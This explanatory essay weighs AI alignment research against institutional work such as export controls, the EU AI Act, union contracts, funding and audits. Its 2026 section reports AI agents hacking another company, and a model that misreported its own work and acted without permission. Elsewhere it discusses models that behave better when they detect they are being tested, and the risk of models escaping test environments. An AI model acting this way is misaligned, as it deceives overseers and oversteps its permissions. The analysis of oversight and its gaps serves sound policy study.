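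### Why replaceable workers lose leverage

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives institutions a reason to serve people even where formal controls such as elections are weak. As AI does more of the work, institutions depend less on people, and people find it harder to change what institutions do.

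Workers have much less bargaining power in a strike if their employer can replace them immediately. Suppose a strike costs a carmaker $1 million a day. The company would then pay up to $30 million to avoid a 30-day strike. If AI and robots could do 95 percent of the strikers' work, the strike would cost $50,000 a day, and the company would pay at most $1.5 million to avoid it. The strikers at Flint in 1937 had bargaining power because General Motors could not make cars without them. The Pacific coast dockworkers sold their work rules in 1960, while employers still needed their agreement.

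*Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, compares the danger with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or other resources instead of their citizens' work. It claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty, and wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens receive substantial public benefits but have little say in government. Mechanize cites Qatar as an example of how well people can live on such income, while Drago replies that many other oil states have treated their people badly. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, and it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Its experience fits the proposal's advice to pass AI taxes before governments lose the incentive to serve their citizens.

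*How to Count AIs* (2026) counters that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners show that this can work, since they defend their incomes at elections without threatening to strike, but they live in countries where the government still needs other people to work and pay taxes. There is no good historical test of whether votes alone would protect everyone if hardly anybody worked.

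Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the same fault Kulveit finds in the Mechanize essay. He thinks they describe forces that further reduce human influence but neglect those that might push back, such as political movements and open conflict. The history of docks and car factories supports him, because workers organised against their employers long before machines had replaced them all. It also suggests that the timing of resistance matters, because those resisting may lose their leverage.

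Part of the disagreement is moral. Barnett objects to AI systems taking power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least acceptable, for people to hand them power willingly through law and trade. Kulveit and colleagues would regard many such transfers as a loss of human control, even if every step were legal.

### Chip licences, the AI Act and screenwriters' contracts

Governments and unions have already made decisions that affect who can develop AI and how employers use it. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in another country. A new rule is meant to prevent this, according to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls (BIS, 2026).

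The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

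The rule changed who may legally use American chips, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on Chinese AI. It does not stop China from making its own chips or affect how American companies divide their gains from AI. It also shows how competition influences policy, since it tries to slow a rival's progress rather than AI itself. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

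The European Union regulates the models directly. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks from them. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

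Developers therefore face a regulator that can penalize them, as Apple and Meta did under the Digital Markets Act. But for models on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Act also exempts some research and testing before release, which may limit its reach over models that companies use only internally. It does not determine who owns the models or require companies to share their profits with workers who lose their jobs.

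American screenwriters bargained over how studios could use AI. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that ran until 1 May 2026. The contract let studios use AI, but AI-written material could not reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios could not require writers to use AI tools, and had to disclose whether any material they gave writers came from AI. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, much as the Pacific coast dockworkers' agreement of 1960 had kept four men working in a ship's hold.

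*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that government agencies should not override bargains like this, because unions represent the people who have to work with AI. But the bargain was narrow. It did not settle whether companies could train AI on writers' scripts, and the union only reserved its right to object. It did not cover people making AI videos outside the studios that had signed the contract, or require those studios to produce as many series as before. The union won these terms because studios still needed its members to write their scripts.

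## How to divide effort between alignment research and institutions

Alignment research and institutional work solve different problems. The screenwriters' contract helped protect writers' pay, which a reliable AI system would not have done, but it could not make AI systems reliable. People who want AI to go well therefore have to decide where the next researcher or dollar would help more. That depends on how much a little extra effort would change as well as on which problem is bigger.

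### People and money in each field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on non-technical AI safety. The technical group includes people who study how models work internally and how to supervise them, but at AI companies it counts only teams that do such work full time. The non-technical group covers policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, although some of the increase comes from including more organisations in the later count.

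*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives rough headcounts, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader noticed that each update had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true totals might be 50 to 100 percent higher, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people. Another reader thought that the analysis missed dozens of organisations. Even if both are right, the field is still very small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

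The non-technical figure covers 49 organisations that work on AI safety. It leaves out unions, courts and legislatures, which made many of the political settlements over electricity, factories and docks.

Funders rarely report spending on alignment research and institutions separately. The largest, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. That total counts some money twice because funders also give through one another. For comparison, *Announcing Trace*, which introduces a database of grants, counts $2.8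 billion since 2003.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* does separate the two fields, but its comparison is for 2023. It counts only individual grants of known size.

| | Technical | Governance and other non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2022 | 300 | 100 |
| Staff, 2025 | 600 | 500 |
| Individual grants, 2023 | $24.6 million | $18.4 million |

A single grant can distort such figures. In 2019 Open Philanthropy promised $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, more than the *Genealogy* counts for all governance grants from 2020 to 2023 combined.

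More money may not help quickly without more people to direct it. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for the same organisation, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but a shortage is plausible when spending nearly triples in a year. If the shortage is real, an experienced person who can find and check good projects would be very valuable to either field.

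### A simple model

Suppose, for illustration, a good outcome requires both alignment and good institutions, and alignment has a 0.6 chance of success while institutions have a 0.3 chance. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18.

| | Alignment | Institutions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| Add 0.05 to alignment | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.195 |
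| Add 0.05 to institutions | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.210 |

Improving institutions helps twice as much as improving alignment here. Better institutions help whenever alignment succeeds, which is 60 percent of the time, while better alignment helps only 30 percent of the time.

To find the best division of a fixed number of people, let *a* be the chance of alignment and *g* the chance of good institutions, and let *a′* and *g′* be the amounts by which one more person would raise each. Moving one person from alignment to institutions adds about *a* × *g′* to the joint chance and subtracts about *g* × *a′*. At the best division these are equal, so no move helps:

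*a′* ÷ *a* = *g′* ÷ *g*

The rule is to divide people so that one more person in either field would raise that field's chance of success by the same proportion. An extra 0.05 is 8.3 percent of 0.6 but 16.7 percent of 0.3, which is why institutions came out ahead. The rule assumes that each additional person in a field achieves less than the one before.

The example also assumes that both gains take the same effort. If the effort that adds 0.05 to alignment would add only 0.02 to institutions, the joint chance is 0.195 when it goes to alignment and 0.192 when it goes to institutions. Institutional work is the better choice only if it gains more than half as many points as alignment work for the same effort.

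Success in one field may also make success in the other more likely. Suppose good institutions force developers to test their systems, so the chance of alignment is 0.81 with good institutions and 0.51 without them. The overall chance of alignment is still 0.6, but adding 0.05 to the chance of good institutions now raises the joint chance by about 0.04 instead of 0.03. Alignment could also make good institutions more likely, perhaps because regulators would then have methods they can require. If the chance of good institutions is 0.4 when alignment succeeds and 0.15 when it fails, adding 0.05 to the chance of alignment raises the joint chance by 0.02 instead of 0.015.

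The assumption that matters most is that anything short of complete success is worthless. If the best outcome instead scores 100, a failure of alignment 0, and aligned AI under bad institutions 40, then a 0.6 chance of alignment and a 0.3 chance of good institutions give an expected score of 34.8. Adding 0.05 to the chance of alignment raises that score by 2.9 points, while adding 0.05 to the chance of good institutions raises it by 1.8, so alignment moves ahead of institutions. At these chances, alignment is the better choice if aligned AI under bad institutions is worth more than about 23 points. Much of the argument over priorities is about how much that outcome is worth, even when nobody gives a figure.

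### The case for putting alignment first

In the earlier cases, people could correct a bad settlement later, even if it took decades. If an AI system pursued its own objectives and nobody could shut it down, there might be no legislature or union able to correct the result. Aligned AI under bad institutions would leave some chance of reform, so on this view that outcome deserves a score well above 23.

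Rules also depend on technical methods that work. An electrical code can specify the thickness of a wire because engineers can calculate how much current the wire will safely carry. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI agent. A law that told developers to make their agents safe would leave the hardest part of the problem, working out how to do it, unsolved.

But better safety methods do not always reduce total risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues model technology races and find that investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. If a new method halves the chance of an accident on each task and the company then triples the number of tasks, accidents rise by half. Someone who finds such a method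 therefore also has a reason to care about deployment rules.

### Who controls an aligned system

An AI system that perfectly follows instructions serves whoever gives them. A government could use it to watch its critics, and an employer could use it to replace staff without sharing the savings. Later reform also depends on people keeping some power to demand it, and they may lose that power if AI makes their work unnecessary.

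If a small group could use aligned AI to rule permanently, that outcome would deserve a very low score. With a score of −50, further alignment work becomes harmful in the model, because successful alignment would lead to tyranny more often than to the best outcome. That score is extreme, since it treats permanent tyranny as worse than losing control of AI altogether. But it shows how two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to work on, because they score the outcomes differently.

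In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI cannot serve human values if the economy that produces it does not. They want an economy that aims at enough for everyone instead of endless growth, and would treat AI as a shared resource. Their point about incentives is convincing, because companies competing for profit have reasons to release systems quickly. Their claim that building advanced AI in today's growth-based economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth is weaker, since a company that wants to grow can still train its model to refuse harmful requests. One more researcher or dollar would also fall far short of replacing the economic system, but some of their narrower proposals, such as caps on resource use, are more achievable.

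Supporters of early institutional work also argue that first rules tend to last. The history of the older technologies only partly supports this, since legislatures rewrote many of the rules decades later. Early rules probably matter most when they determine who can change the later ones, as with a law that lets a regulator inspect models before their developers become too powerful to refuse.

### MIRI's turn to politics

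The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It turned to alignment around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. In 2020 it acknowledged that a major research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably now come before research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project.

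MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to slow AI down. Public statements by prominent researchers and interest from American senators had encouraged MIRI. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) still considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research.

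This is consistent with the rule about proportional gains. Adding 0.05 to a very low chance of alignment would be a large proportional improvement, but MIRI doubted that more research could achieve this before smarter-than-human AI arrived. Suppose alignment has a 2 percent chance without a long pause and a 30 percent chance with one, and governments have a 5 percent chance of agreeing to a pause. Raising the chance of a pause by one percentage point adds 0.28 percentage points to the overall chance of alignment. Research that raises the 2 percent to 2.2 percent adds only 0.19 points. A pessimist with these beliefs would work on the pause, even though it would probably fail.

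Great optimism about alignment can also lead people to choose work on institutions. If alignment already has a 95 percent chance of success, researchers can add at most five percentage points, while institutions may have much more room to improve. Technical work looks best to people who think that alignment is uncertain and that more research would substantially raise the chance of success.

Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the new strategy. In a note to the update, one of them argued that research was MIRI's greater strength and that it should do technical work in support of safety standards. Over the next one to three years, this person expected more from persuading AI companies and building scientific agreement than from regulation. A reader worried that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would discourage people from doing technical research. Governments have not agreed to the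 halt MIRI wants. Technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, so there was no general retreat from research, but nobody knows how many people would have joined otherwise.

### Tests and pauses in 2026

A recent case at OpenAI gives some evidence of how technical tests and company rules depend on each other. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it tightened network controls, monitoring and alignment standards, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

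In September OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI released a later version in November.

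Without alignment tests, OpenAI might not have found these problems before its customers did. But the results mattered only because the company was willing to act on them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a company rule under which an alignment evaluation can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI wrote that rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so another company could reach a different decision on the same evidence.

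A company can also withdraw its own rules. Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally if its safety measures did not keep up with its models, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. Better tests cannot solve that problem, but a law that applied to all of the companies would reduce the disadvantage.

The law in turn depends on the tests. Some models recognise when they are being evaluated, and may then behave better than they normally would. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90 percent of its tests and behaves well on all of those. It will misbehave on only 0.5 percent of its tests, so a regulator with a limit of 1 percent would approve it even though its ordinary rate is five times the limit. OpenAI cautioned in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence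 of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness. The European Commission can now evaluate models under the AI Act, but until researchers can reduce or measure the effect of this awareness, good scores will give the Commission less assurance than they should.

### Evaluations, standards, audits and insurance

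Some alignment research is also work on institutions. Sarkar and Faik (2026) explain in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* that even the most technical alignment methods involve decisions about people and organisations. When a company trains a model on human feedback, somebody chooses who will rate the answers, what guidelines they will follow, how much to pay them and how to settle their disagreements. The ratings influence the model's values, so a decision to change the raters affects both the training data and whose judgment counts.

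Evaluations are useful to both fields if someone outside the company can rely on them. A researcher might develop a test that AI models cannot easily recognise, a standards body might specify how to run it, and an auditor might check that the company ran it on the model it sells. A weakness at any stage can make the others useless. In the probability model, such work could improve both chances. Adding 0.03 to each would raise the joint chance from 0.18 to about 0.208, nearly as much as adding 0.05 to institutions alone.

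Auditors need access to secrets as well as good methods. Manifund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety, for starting inspections between leading AI companies under independent supervision. Before a model's release, inspectors would look for security risks such as leaks or the model escaping its test environment. Nuclear history suggests that trust will be hard to establish. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI companies that compete for the same customers have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

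Liability insurance could give companies a financial reason to be careful, because insurers can charge safer companies less, and a regulator would not have to specify every precaution. But this works only if the law makes companies liable for the harm, and it works badly for harms larger than anyone could pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million. If the law requires $100 billion of insurance, a fair premium is about $100 million, a tenth of the expected damage. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent and limited harms, such as bad advice or leaked data, than to catastrophes.

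### What electrical safety can teach

Early electrical safety is an attractive precedent for AI because engineers, insurers and governments all contributed to it. People who work on AI policy have drawn several lessons from it, some much better than others.

Accidents create short periods in which governments will act, so reformers should have proposals ready. New York brought down its dangerous overhead wires only after the deaths of 1889. Others will have proposals ready too, as Edison did when he called for a ban on his competitors' alternating current. After a serious AI accident, a company might call for rules that would burden its rivals without fixing the cause of the accident.

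Early experts also have unusual influence. The engineers and insurers who wrote the first rules for electrical wiring shaped the codes that followed. This is a reason for some alignment researchers to spend time on standards now, while few other people understand the problems and governments have not settled on their methods.

The comparison with Britain's Central Electricity Board is less useful. It shows that government action can help an industry, but the Board built a grid that private firms had failed to build, while most AI rules would let governments inspect or restrict what companies already do. Household fuses, which limit how much current a home can draw, are also a doubtful precedent for limiting computing power. Nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous, and a developer can rent it abroad.

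The hazards differ even more. Electrical accidents were frequent, visible and local, so insurers could learn from each fire and cities could learn from one another. Unlike wiring, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If people lost control of an advanced AI system, they might not get the chance to write a better safety code. The history of electrical safety is therefore a fair guide to the ordinary failures of AI products but a poor guide to loss of control.

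### Timing and personal fit

Both kinds of work take time to produce results. Hatz describes Toby Ord's argument for doing AI safety research early, rather than leaving it until just before the most powerful systems arrive. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and Ord expects rival AI developers to stay similarly close behind. The leader would then have little time to stop and do safety research. For the same reason, an agreement between rivals would be valuable.

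Political opportunities can be brief. Zaidi and Dafoe found that governments seriously considered international control of nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. People hoping for an international agreement on AI would need a plan before the opportunity came, and the plan would have to look fair to countries that are behind in AI.

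Researchers may also lose influence as AI matures. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* bases this prediction on the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and expects the state to take more control, for example by restricting exports. The United States now requires licences to export advanced chips, which fits that forecast. If the rest of the forecast is right, researchers who want to influence policy should do so soon, while people who want to become senior officials may have more power later.

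An individual's skills can easily outweigh these general considerations. In the first example, institutional work was twice as valuable for an equal gain, but someone who is three times as effective at alignment research should still choose research. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few of those mathematicians would be as good at drafting laws. A lawyer who understands legislatures would probably contribute little to alignment research, so they should not choose it just because the problem seems more urgent.

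### How institutional work can backfire

The model has so far left out the risk that a political campaign may make institutions worse. It might provoke opposition or produce a weak law that reassures the public and delays a better one. Suppose a project has a 70 percent chance of adding 0.05 to the chance of good institutions and a 30 percent chance of subtracting 0.05. On average it adds only 0.02, less than the 0.025 it would need to match a gain of 0.05 in alignment. Careful institutional work can therefore be worth much more than bold work that might backfire.

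Funders have started to take this risk into account. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked nine outside organisations in 2026 for non-binding advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do harm as well as good. Such a panel may catch a plan that would obviously inflame opposition, but its members belong to the same small field as many applicants and may overlook the same problems.

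Companies can also shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. American utilities accepted state regulation partly because it protected their monopolies. Large AI companies could support licensing requirements that only they can afford to meet. Regulators who depend on those companies for tests and expertise may find it hard to notice that the rules favor them. Public funding for independent evaluators would help, as would employing technical staff who do not expect to work next for a company they inspect.

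Funders of institutional work may have their own interests. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the giving Manifund expects in 2026, so many policy organisations may hesitate to disagree with it. By default it gives away the shares it receives when it invests in AI companies, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to be the second-largest funder, owns a large part of OpenAI and could lose money if governments slowed the company down.
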